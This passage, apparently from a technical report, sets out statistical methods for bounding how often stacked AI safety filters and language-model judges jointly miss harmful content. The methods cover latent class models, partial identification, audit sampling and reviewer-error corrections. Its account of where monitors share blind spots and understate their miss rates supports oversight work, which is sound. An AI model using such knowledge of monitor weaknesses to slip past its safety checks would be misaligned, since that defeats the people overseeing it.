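An analyst who doesn't know which errors are correlated might first fit the independence model and see which pairs of filters agree more often than it predicts. Medical researchers commonly do this by plotting the difference between the observed and predicted correlation for each pair. These plots are much better at showing that the model fits poorly than at identifying which pairs have correlated errors.

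In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, with correlated errors between tests 1 and 2 among diseased people. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The plots pointed to tests 1 and 2 only 12.1% of the time, and to tests 3 and 4, whose errors were not correlated, 64.9% of the time.

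One of the settings shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so any two would agree on 82% of people if their errors were independent. The correlation raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The independence model could nearly fit this by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests, and it predicted 86%. But this required underestimating the accuracy of tests 3 and 4, so the model predicted that they would agree only 79% of the time. Their actual agreement was still 82%, so the plot showed excess agreement between the wrong two tests. In the few settings where the plots worked as intended, tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2.

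Stronger correlations and larger samples made the plots more misleading. With 5,000 people, the plots pointed to the wrong pair 80% of the time and the right one 17% of the time. A filter team that followed them could model a correlation between its two independent filters, while the two that share a flaw would still appear highly accurate.

The diagnostics were better at detecting that the model was wrong somewhere. They did so in 65% to 74% of data sets overall, depending on the method, and in 81% to 87% of those with 5,000 people. The estimated sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 were typically 9 percentage points too high, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 18% of the time.

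Another option is to include every pair and use *shrinkage priors*, which pull small correlations towards zero and leave large ones mostly alone. Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) found that this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs, provided that errors were correlated only among diseased people and the model allowed correlations only there. Even then, with 2,000 people, the method identified only about half of the truly correlated pairs in the leishmaniasis and tuberculosis scenarios. When the researchers allowed correlations in both classes, diseased and healthy, it identified 13% to 15% of the truly correlated pairs, and with 5,000 people barely half of the model fits converged. A model of safety filters probably needs to allow correlations in both classes, since filters can share false alarms as well as misses.

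### Repeated verdicts from one language model

Researchers have recently adapted these ideas to language-model judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, first posted in October 2025, models a single judge that scores each item several times. The model, called beta-binomial, draws each item's probability of a wrong verdict from a beta distribution and adds one parameter, ρ, which is the φ between two runs on the same item. It can then be used to calculate the share of items that all the runs would miss, for any number of runs. If each run misses 10% of harmful items and ρ is 0.5, ten runs would all miss 1.3% of them, compared with one in ten billion if the runs were independent.

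The beta distribution supplies most of the missing information, but the judge must also score each item often enough. Zhang and Martinez prove that if ρ is unknown, four runs per item are not always enough and five almost always are. In their example, a judge checks whether answers are correct, and two different situations produce exactly the same verdict counts with four runs per item. In the first, half the answers are correct, the judge accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and ρ is 0.5. In the second, a quarter of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 38% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and ρ is 0.71.

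The new model's uncertainty estimates were much more realistic than the independence model's. On a set of questions with about equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels in 19 of 21 settings, while the independence model's intervals never did. But the new model's intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the independence model's.

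The correction was less successful at removing the bias. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and ten runs per item, the estimate was 1.6 percentage points too low when ρ was 0.5, 10 points too low at 0.75 and 19 points too low at 0.9. With the standard prompt, six of the seven real judges had a ρ above 0.7 on the balanced question set, in the range where the correction works badly.

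Revealing some true labels improved the prevalence estimates. When the judge was better than chance, labels for 10% of the items cut the average error from 12 points to 3. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that their share of correct answers nearly matched that of the whole set. In a simulation with 50 randomly chosen labels among 500 items, the model's typical error was 3.7 points with a fairly accurate judge, compared with 6.8 from the labels alone. With a weak judge, the errors were 6.4 and 6.5 points, so the verdicts on unlabelled items added almost nothing. The labels did not make the model better at ranking individual items in either case.

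The method covers repeated runs of one judge rather than a set of different filters, and Zhang and Martinez didn't test it on safety data.

### Several judges and the Ising model

In January 2026 Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed an Ising-model method for different judges. Within each class, harmful or harmless, the model has the same form as the log-linear model with pair terms. The most flexible version lets the pair terms differ between the two classes, so the strength of the evidence from agreement among certain judges can vary with the combination.

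One of the three tests resembles safety filtering. Six language models judged whether online comments were toxic, and the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had said so. The flexible Ising model labelled 79% of comments correctly. A version with the same pair terms in both classes got 77%, and a weighted vote that assumes independence got 72%.

This is good evidence that modelling dependence can improve a panel's decisions, but it doesn't show that the model can estimate a miss rate. The researchers reported overall accuracy, which combines misses with false alarms. They also sampled equally from four levels of toxicity, so harmful comments were far more common than in ordinary traffic. And the method gives the same label to every comment with the same pattern of verdicts. If six filters formed a blocking chain, all the system's misses would be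 among the items that every filter passed, and the model couldn't pick them out.

### What a filter team can defend

A team can more easily justify a correlation by how its filters work than by how well a model fits. Filters that share a base model, training data or a preprocessing step belong in one correlated group. Kohli's judges were correlated almost as strongly across companies as within them, so it would be safer to put all language-model judges in that group, whoever made them. Text rules can go in a separate group, but the team should also try a modest positive correlation between the groups, because Yang's tests couldn't establish that rules and judges err independently. The team also needs separate correlations for false alarms.

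The team should then refit the model with several priors, including some that make strong correlation likely, and with more than one form of dependence. Before looking at any verdicts, it can calculate the range of system miss rates that each prior implies. If fitting the model barely changes that range, the data have contributed little, and readers of the estimate need to know that.

For each fit, a team should calculate the system miss rate from the model's joint probability that every filter misses a harmful item. Multiplying the separate miss rates would reintroduce the independence assumption. In the running example, a team sure that its filters raise no false alarms could report a system miss rate between 1.5% and 8.0%, depending on the form of the correlation. Even that range leaves out any harmful items that no filter can recognise.

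## What can be said without assuming how the errors are related?

If a team knows each filter's miss rate but not how the misses are related, it can still bound the system's miss rate. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful items together miss between 0% and 10%, and at least 1% if their misses aren't negatively correlated. A team that has only the filters' verdicts can't give a useful range, because any share of the traffic could be harmful. It also needs some outside fact, such as an upper limit on prevalence or a lower limit on one filter's sensitivity.

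Statisticians call this approach partial identification. The analyst reports every answer consistent with the data and a few defensible assumptions, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left.

### When the separate miss rates are known

For two filters in a blocking chain, the range is:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ system miss rate ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The upper end holds because the pair can't miss more than its better filter misses alone. The lower end is above zero only if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, because some of the misses must then overlap. For a cascade, the system miss rate lies between the larger of the two miss rates and their sum.

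The combined miss rate can reach the lower end of the range when the filters catch different items. Suppose half the harmful items concern biology and half concern cybersecurity, and each of two specialised filters catches 90% of its own half and nothing else. Each filter then misses 55% of all harmful items. Multiplying the two miss rates gives about 30%, but the pair misses only 10%, which is 55% + 55% − 100%.

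With more filters, the upper limit on a blocking chain's miss rate is still the smallest single miss rate. If a team has measured how often any two of its filters both miss, that joint miss rate is a lower upper limit. Two filters in the running example jointly miss 3.56%, so a chain of all three misses between 0% and 3.56%. The true figure is 1.48%.

Pairwise overlaps are easier to misuse in a cascade, which fails if any stage fails. In the running example, adding the three miss rates gives 30%, which counts shared misses more than once. Subtracting all three pairwise overlaps gives 19.3%, which is too low to be a ceiling because the cascade actually misses 20.8%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies pipelines of this kind and shows that, for a valid ceiling, one can subtract only enough overlaps to link the stages without forming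 a loop. With three filters, that means subtracting two overlaps, which gives a ceiling of 22.9%.

These ranges are for teams that have only a separate miss rate for each filter, such as from two vendors' test reports. Both rates must apply to the same kind of traffic. A team that has run both filters on the same labelled items should instead count the items both filters missed.

### Assuming only that the correlation is not negative

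If the misses are independent or positively correlated, the lower bound on a blocking chain's miss rate rises to m₁m₂. For Claude Haiku and Claude Opus in Yang's test, the range is then 1.1% to 10.5%, which contains the measured joint miss rate of 5.2%.

Assuming that errors aren't negatively correlated is reasonable for filters of the same kind, because the average covariance in Eckhardt and Lee's model is a variance, which can't be negative. Fixing all the filters against the same test cases may make their remaining misses even more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off for programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

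Assuming that errors are non-negatively correlated is less safe for filters of different kinds. Yang's text rules missed 75 of the 560 actions and Claude Sonnet missed 95. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 13 of the same actions, but they missed 10. The difference is well within chance, but assuming non-negative correlation would have put the lower bound on the joint miss rate above the measured rate.

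The assumption is wrong for filters that specialise, like the biology and cybersecurity pair, and doubtful when a team trains a second filter on the first one's misses. Feldt (1998) drew on Littlewood and Miller's theorems in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* to argue that developers can deliberately seek this kind of complementarity. A team that has tried to build complementary filters should keep the original lower bound.

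With three or more filters, the product of the miss rates is a floor on the combined miss rate if each added filter is at least as likely to miss harmful items that all the earlier filters missed as it is to miss harmful items in general. Non-negative correlation between every pair isn't enough. The earlier three-filter table includes a case where every pair had a φ of 0.4 but no harmful item got past all three.

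### What verdicts alone allow

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, by Xiaohong Chen, Ashesh Rambachan and Elie Tamer, finds that the verdicts of a panel of language models alone provide no information about prevalence without assumptions about how the models' errors are related.

The proof takes a few lines. Let π be the prevalence, and let p(u) be the share of all items that receive a given pattern of verdicts u. Let q₁(u) and q₀(u) be the shares of harmful and harmless items that receive it. Then:

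p(u) = πq₁(u) + (1 − π)q₀(u)

Suppose that harmful and harmless items receive every pattern equally often, so that q₁ and q₀ both equal p. The right-hand side becomes πp(u) + (1 − π)p(u), which equals p(u) for any π, so every prevalence from 0 to 1 fits the verdicts. The verdicts also fit any system miss rate from 0%, where at least one filter flagged each harmful item, to 100%, where no filter flagged any of them.

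An analyst who adds the assumption that harmful items tend to get more flags than harmless ones also has to specify how large the difference is. The usual formal versions of this assumption require only that harmful items tend to get "at least as many" flags, which is also true of useless filters. Requiring a strict difference hardly helps, since the difference could be tiny.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a method's 95% confidence intervals are valid under every possible dependence between the errors, at least 90% of them must run from 0 to 1, however large the sample. Latent class models avoid this result only by restricting the dependence.

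### Adding a validated floor

The range becomes informative once separate evidence shows that the filters are at least moderately accurate. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as one filter's verdict or the share of filters that flag an item. Suppose validation shows that the score averages at least a on harmful items, and that one minus the score averages at least b on harmless items. For a single filter's verdict, a and b are floors under its sensitivity and specificity. If the score averages w over all traffic, then:

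(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ prevalence ≤ w ÷ a

The upper limit holds because harmful items contribute at least *a* times the prevalence to *w*. The lower limit holds because harmless items contribute only a limited amount to *w*, so harmful items must account for the rest. Neither limit requires any assumption about how the filters' errors are related.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses, using verdicts from three older language models. Experts had labelled 65% of the responses as toxic and the rest as non-toxic.

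| Model | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true prevalence must lie in all three ranges, but GPT-4's range is inside the other two, so the weaker models don't narrow it. The full record of which models agreed on which responses didn't narrow it either. Replacing the measured accuracies with their lower confidence limits widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%, which is a better estimate because it allows for uncertainty in those accuracies.

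The range widens more if the analyst discards the models' names and keeps only the number of flags on each response, growing from 49.7–70.7% to 34.8–73.1%. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only these counts remained, and the range was 55.4–100%. A service should therefore store each filter's result separately.

In the same data, 14.2% of the toxic responses got past all three models, about three times the 4.5% that multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. The separate miss rates and an assumption of non-negative correlation would only have placed this joint miss rate between 4.5% and 20.5%.

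Floors are less helpful when harm is rare. The single filter in the report's first table flags 1.089% of traffic. With validated floors of 90% for sensitivity and 99% for specificity, that flag rate implies a prevalence between 0.09% and 1.21%. The true value is 0.1%. If the specificity floor were 98.9%, the lower end would fall to zero, because false alarms could then account for every flag.

### From prevalence to the miss rate

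Reviewers can remove the false alarms by labelling everything the filters flag. In a blocking chain, the system miss rate then depends on one unknown:

system miss rate = 1 − (share of all traffic caught and confirmed harmful ÷ prevalence)

In the running example, two filters catch 9,644 harmful items in a million, or 0.964% of traffic. With no limit on prevalence, the system miss rate could be anything from 0% to 99%. If the team knows that prevalence is between 1.0% and 1.2%, the system miss rate is between 3.6% and 19.6%. This calculation requires no assumption about the correlation, because the confirmed catches already reflect any overlap between the filters.

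The result is very sensitive to prevalence. Increasing the prevalence by a fifth, from 1.0% to 1.2%, raises the miss rate more than fivefold. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the team would have to show that prevalence is below 1.015%.

A lower bound on one filter's sensitivity can also limit the pair's miss rate. Filter A caught 9,000 of the confirmed items. If it catches at least 85% of all harmful items, there are at most 9,000 ÷ 0.85, or 10,588, harmful items, and the pair misses at most 8.9% of them. From the separate miss rates alone, the team could conclude only that the pair misses at most 15%. The lower bound on the pair's miss rate is still 0%, because the filters could together have caught every harmful item.

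The floor has to hold for live traffic, and one estimated from an easier test set could be far too high. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee cite an analysis of three AI judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third.

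Ameur and colleagues suggest using a judge's verdicts only on the kinds of items for which its accuracy has been checked, and treating the rest as unknown. In their example, a fifth of the runs were of an unchecked kind, so the success rate was estimated to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the accuracy measured on short runs to all runs gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

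### When the labels come from another imperfect test

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the range of possible values for a test's accuracy when the reference test also makes mistakes, at known rates. The method first calculates how many sick people the reference test must have missed, then considers the best and worst results the new test could have had on them.

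Obradović applied it to a rapid COVID-19 test that its manufacturer had compared with laboratory PCR tests in 460 people with symptoms. PCR found 117 infections, and the rapid test missed 18 of them, an apparent miss rate of 15.4%. But PCR catches only about 90% of infections. If PCR gives no false positives, there were about 130 infections, and PCR missed 13 of them. The rapid test was positive for only five of the people who had tested negative on PCR, so it caught at most five of those 13 infections and perhaps none. It therefore missed between 26 and 31 of the 130 infections, or 20% to 24%, well above the apparent rate.

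The range can be narrowed by assuming what Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference test misses a case, the new test is more likely than not to miss it too. This is plausible for two COVID-19 tests that use swabs from the same place, since a swab may have picked up no virus. The assumption didn't change the range in the example above, but among 877 people without symptoms it narrowed the range from 29–38% to 33–38%.

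Many teams now use an AI judge to label the items they use to test their filters. Suppose the traffic contains 1,000 harmful items, and the judge recognises 900 of them and raises no false alarms. If 45 of those 900 got past every filter, the apparent miss rate is 5%. The system could have missed any number of the other 100, so the true rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%. If the system tends to miss what the judge misses, it missed at least 50 of the 100, and the range is 9.5% to 14.5%. Hossain and colleagues give good reason to expect this, since language-model judges share training data, model families and post-training methods.

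People could determine the system miss rate by reviewing the items that the filters flagged and the judge passed. If 30 of these turned out to be harmful, the filters missed the other 70 harmful items that the judge passed, and the system miss rate would be 11.5%. Without such a review, and with harm this rare, the upper end of the range for the system miss rate can't fall below the judge's own miss rate. A judge that misses 10% of harmful items therefore isn't enough on its own to establish that a system misses only 1%.

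The team also needs to know the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a judge by its true-positive and false-positive rates and combines its many verdicts with a few human labels. If a team knows only that the judge's sensitivity is between 85% and 95%, it can repeat the calculation across that interval. If the judge tends to wrongly agree with the filters, the example's range becomes about 7% to 19%. The judge's false alarms can widen this range much further. When harm is rare, most items the judge calls harmful may be harmless, in which case the apparent miss rate mostly measures how often the filters pass harmless items.

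### A table of correlations

A team that knows each filter's miss rate should report the system miss rate over a stated range of correlations. The table below does this for three pairs of filters in a blocking chain. It covers the values of φ that Yang measured, from near zero between rules and judges to 0.60 between two judges.

| φ | Filters miss 10% and 10% | Filters miss 5% and 20% | Filters miss 15% and 15% |
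| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 0.55% | 0.56% | 1.61% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 2.25% |
| 0.05 | 1.45% | 1.44% | 2.89% |
| 0.15 | 2.35% | 2.31% | 4.16% |
| 0.40 | 4.6% | 4.49% | 7.35% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | Impossible | 9.9% |
| Highest possible | 10% | 5% | 15% |

The last column matters if the team isn't sure that its filters miss only 10%. At a φ of 0.4, the system miss rate is nearly three percentage points higher if each filter misses 15% instead.

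The team should choose the range of φ before seeing the results and state where the range came from. Ameur and colleagues point out that a limit on the dependence between three judges can't be derived from those judges' verdicts, so it has to come from another source, such as human labels. If no such limit is available, they recommend reporting the estimate under independence along with a curve that shows how it changes as dependence grows.

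For longer chains, a single φ doesn't determine the system's miss rate. It is clearer to take the harmful items that reach each new filter and vary the share it misses. In the running example, 3.56% of harmful items reach the third filter. If it misses 10% of those, the same share it misses of all harmful items, the system misses 0.36%. If it misses half, the system misses 1.8%, and if it misses them all, the third filter adds nothing.

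### Are wide ranges useless?

Even a range as wide as 0% to 10% can settle a decision. If the service can tolerate a system miss rate of 12%, the pair is good enough whatever the correlation. If it needs 0.5% or lower, the pair will fail unless its misses are negatively correlated, and the team should look for a better filter instead of a better estimate.

The range also shows which additional data are worth collecting. In the running example, lowering the upper bound on prevalence from 1.2% to 1.05% would cut the highest possible system miss rate from 19.6% to 8.2%, while another million unlabelled items would barely change it. A random audit of passed items would directly estimate how many harmful items the system misses.

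Some decisions need a single number, which a wide range can't provide. Nothing in the data makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends, so taking the midpoint doesn't solve this. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues in which the true values were off-centre, ranking AI agents by the midpoints of their ranges never gave the correct order in 1,000 attempts. Ranking one agent above another only when their ranges didn't overlap left some agents unranked but never contradicted the true order.

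The narrower alternatives are often narrow because they make an assumption. In the running example, a safety team that relied on the capture-recapture interval would have been confident in an estimate that was wrong by a factor of at least five.

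## How should a small number of labels be spent?

Most of the labels should go to items that every filter passed, because all the system's misses are among them. Labeling a random sample of these items gives an upper limit on the system miss rate, no matter how the filters' errors are related. When harm is rare, a useful limit requires thousands of labels. A scorer that picks out suspicious items can make the estimate much more precise, but it does little to lower the limit.

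### Random audits

In the running example, two filters catch 9,644 of 10,000 harmful items. The other 356 are among the 990,356 items that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that a method with labels only on flagged items must allow for the possibility that every passed item is harmful.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen passed items and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the passed items were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. For a clean sample of *n* items, the upper 95% limit on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Here that limit corresponds to about 2,960 misses, so the system miss rate could be as high as 2,960 ÷ (2,960 + 9,644), or 23.5%.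 A clean sample is also weak evidence that the filters are good, because 356 misses would still produce one 70% of the time.

The limit is looser when harm is rarer. The single filter in the first table caught 90 harmful items and passed 98,911 items. Finding no harmful items in a sample of 1,000 passed items would still be consistent with as many as 296 misses, or a miss rate of up to 77%.

To show that the system miss rate in the running example is below 5%, the team must rule out 508 or more misses, which takes a clean sample of about 5,800 items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on how far choosing the items more cleverly can reduce this. An audit needs at least about 1,750 labels on average to give false assurance no more than 5% of the time and succeed 95% of the time when there are no misses, even if reviewers choose each item based on what they have already found. If 508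 harmful items are scattered at random among the passed ones, reviewers who read too few items will often see none of the 508, and then they can't distinguish this traffic from traffic with no misses.

The team would probably fail the 5% test anyway, because with 356 misses, a sample of 5,800 items would contain no misses only about one time in eight. Estimating the number of misses would take even more labels. Reviewers would have to read about 44,500 items to find 16 misses on average, and finding 16 would give a 95% interval of about 200 to 580 misses, or a system miss rate of 2.1% to 5.7%.

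Flagged items need far fewer labels. If reviewers can't label them all, they can sample both groups and use:

upper limit on system miss rate = U ÷ (U + L)

U is the upper limit on harmful items among those passed, and L is the lower limit on harmful items among those flagged. If reviewers label 500 of the 9,644 flagged items and find them all harmful, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 23.5% to 27.6%. Almost all of this increase comes from splitting the 5% allowance for error between two samples.

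These limits hold only if the team settled on the filters and the audit rules before seeing the labels. If the team finds three misses and changes a filter to catch them, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new system, because the old sample will make the system look better than it is.

### Sampling suspicious items more heavily

Random sampling spends most of its labels on items that are obviously harmless. *Stratified sampling* divides the passed items into groups, for example by score, and samples each group separately. *Importance sampling* gives suspicious items a higher chance of selection, then gives each find less weight the likelier its selection was. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two. For counting misses, their estimator is:

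estimated misses = sum over groups of [(1 ÷ *n*) × sum of (1 ÷ *q*) over the harmful items found]

Here *n* is the number of draws from the group, and *q* is the probability that a single draw picks that item. If a group has 10,000 items with equal chances of being picked, each miss found in 500 draws counts as 20 misses. A miss with five times the average chance counts as 4. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every item that might be harmful has some chance of being picked.

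Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested the method on six data sets, counting every kind of classification error. The table shows some of their results. A gain of 9 means the mean squared error was one ninth of that from random sampling with the same number of labels.

| Data set | Error rate | Labels | Gain from stratifying | Gain from importance sampling | Gain from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
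| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Combining importance sampling with groups isn't always the best choice, but it protects against a bad scorer. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, and adding groups corrected this. The largest gains came where errors were rare, which is encouraging for filters, but even the rarest errors in the table were 12 times as common as misses among the passed items in the running example.

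Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. The weight of each item in the sampling is:

weight = views × (scoreᵞ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's safety models. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and the small constant ε gives every item some chance of being sampled. With γ set to 1, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples weighted by views alone.

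Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few items carried very large weights. Making the scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63% without adding noticeable bias. However, violating items in the original simulation scored 0.8 on average and harmless ones 0.2. Violating items that have got past several filters are unlikely to score so much higher than harmless ones, especially if the scores come from those same filters.

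### Misses that the scorer overlooks

Suppose a good scorer puts 90% of the misses in the top 1% of passed traffic. That group then has 9,904 items and about 320 of the 356 misses, so about one in 31 of its items is a miss. A team with 1,000 labels spends 500 on this group and 500 on the other 980,452 items.

The team finds about 16 misses in the top group, so the total there is roughly 180 to 510. The sample from the rest will almost certainly contain no misses, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5,900 misses there. Even if the team knew the exact number in the top group, it could conclude only that the system miss rate is below 39%. A plain random sample of 1,000 with no misses would have given a limit of 23.5%.

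The estimate itself has a mean squared error 4.6 times lower than under plain random sampling. Most of the remaining error arises because, about one time in 55, the sample from the rest includes a harmful item, which then counts as 1,961 misses. Putting about 770 of the 1,000 labels in the rest would minimise the error, but the team can't calculate this division without knowing roughly how many misses the rest contains.

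*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends using a random pilot audit to estimate how best to divide the labels. A second wave then favours items whose labels are hardest to predict, while keeping every item's chance of being labelled above a set minimum. In simulations this gained little, since the variance of uniform auditing was only 7.7% above the best possible. The gain could be larger when most of the harm is in a small group, as here, but the pilot would need to be large to find any harm in the rest.

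An ordinary confidence interval can hide this problem. The usual formula estimates the variation within each group from the labels, so a group whose sample contains no misses appears to contribute no uncertainty. If there were 2,000 misses in the rest, the sample of 500 would contain none of them 36% of the time. The team would then report an interval of about 165 to 470 misses, when the true total was 2,320. For groups where the sample contains no misses, the team should use the rule of three instead.

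The scorer may also miss the same items as the filters. If it ranks all 356 misses outside the top 1%, the same 1,000 labels will include no misses five times out of six, and the estimate will be zero. The 500 clean labels on the items it ranks as most suspicious would show only that the scorer and the filters agree. It is safer to take scores from a different kind of source, such as user reports or text rules where the filters are language models, and to reserve a fixed share of the labels for a plain random sample.

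### When reviewers make mistakes

When harm is this rare, even a very careful reviewer can produce more false finds than real ones. In the running example, a reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as harmful would report about 990 false finds and 356 real ones after reading all the passed traffic. The same proportions apply to a random sample, so the estimated system miss rate would be about 12% instead of 3.6%.

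The simplest remedy is to review every find again. A sample of 44,500 would contain only about 60 finds, so this takes little work. It won't remove all the errors, because two reviewers, like two filters, may make the same mistakes. Dobi and colleagues report that most of their AI labeller's false positives were borderline rather than plainly harmless, and a second reviewer may well misjudge those too.

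A statistical correction is possible if the team knows the reviewers' error rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard one, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity here are the reviewer's. The numerator subtracts the expected false positives, and the denominator adjusts for harmful items the reviewer missed.

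The correction is sensitive to small changes in the data when the true share is low. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study had found one false positive among 32 uninfected people, a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would be 5.7% if the separate study had found no false positives, and negative if it had found two.

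For the filters, suppose the team measures the reviewer's false-find rate on 2,000 items known to be harmless. It should expect two false finds. Even if the reviewer recognises every harmful item and the sample is large enough to fix the observed share exactly, the result depends on that small number:

| False finds among 2,000 harmless items | Corrected number of misses | System miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
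| 0 | 1,346 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 851 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 356 | 3.6% |
| 3 | Below zero | Impossible |

The chance of three or more false finds is about one in three. Reducing this source of standard error to half the true share of misses would take about 31,000 known harmless items.

The interval must also allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, illustrate this with a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people, of whom about 5% tested positive. The test's specificity was estimated at 100%, with a 95% interval from 96.5% to 100%. The corrected prevalence ranges from 1.9% to 6.1% across that interval, but an analyst who treated the specificity as known would report a narrow range. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and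 Gladen proposed, which allows for this uncertainty, performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation.

Pinterest normally reports its estimate without the correction. Dobi and colleagues advise applying it once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also estimate the labeller's error rates from a random part of the same daily sample, because a more convenient test set can give the wrong rates.

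Harmful items that reviewers miss raise the upper limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. A hurried reviewer may also miss an item that got past two filters. If reviewers recognise at least 80% of the harmful items they read, the limit from a clean sample is divided by 0.8. For the sample of 1,000, this would raise the highest possible system miss rate from 23.5% to 27.7%.

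### Reference labels in a latent class model

A few random labels can also correct a latent class model. The model's formula has a term for each class when an item is unlabelled, but only the term for the known class when it is labelled. Labelled items therefore show directly how often filters miss the same items, so the estimate doesn't rely only on an assumed form of dependence.

Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 how much the assumed form of dependence matters. In 2008, they found that reference labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to that assumption, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of schistosomiasis tests, also suggests getting reference labels for some cases, because analysts usually can't tell the forms of dependence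 apart with ten or fewer tests.

In the three-filter version of the running example, labels help most on the 623 items that only one filter flagged. Three explanations fitted the filters' verdicts exactly, with system miss rates of 0.014%, 1.48% and 34%. The first implies that only 72 of the 623 items are harmful, whereas the other two imply that all of them are. Labelling ten of these items at random and finding all ten harmful would be enough to reject the first explanation.

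The other two explanations differ only in the items that every filter passed. Under the third, 5,148 of those items are harmful, so labeling a random 2,000 would turn up about ten harmful items. Under the second, it would probably turn up none. Finding none would rule out the third explanation. More labels are needed to separate explanations that predict closer numbers of misses. Ruling out the log-linear model's estimate of 855 misses would take about 3,500 labels with no harmful items among them, and ruling out the estimate of 372 from the normally distributed difficulty score would take about 8,000.

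Labelling "a small percentage" of items can therefore have different results for filters than for medical tests. Labelling a random 1% of the million items would take 10,000 labels and find about 100 harmful items, but only one or two that got past all three filters. This may be enough to stabilise the estimate of each filter's miss rate, but the estimate of the system miss rate would still depend heavily on the statistical model.

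A team can sample some combinations of filter verdicts more heavily than others, but within each combination it must randomly choose which items to label, or it will reintroduce verification bias.

### Planted test items

Some teams may prefer to insert known harmful items into live traffic and count how many get through, which avoids having to search for rare misses. If the filters stop all of 300 planted items, the 95% upper bound on the system's miss rate for items of that kind is about 1%, by the rule of three.

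Planted items measure the miss rate only for items of the same kind. In the running example, two filters would miss 0.04% of planted items if the team planted only easy ones, and 17.6% if it planted only hard ones. The true rate of 3.56% depends on the mix of easy and hard items in real traffic, which the team can't learn from planted items. A team also tends to plant attacks it has already thought of.

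Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari include a formal version of such a test, in which the analyst starts with relevant items, generates variants by a method declared in advance, and sets an upper bound on how often they escape detection. The guarantee covers only the declared method, so a guarantee for paraphrasing, for example, does not cover requests in another language.

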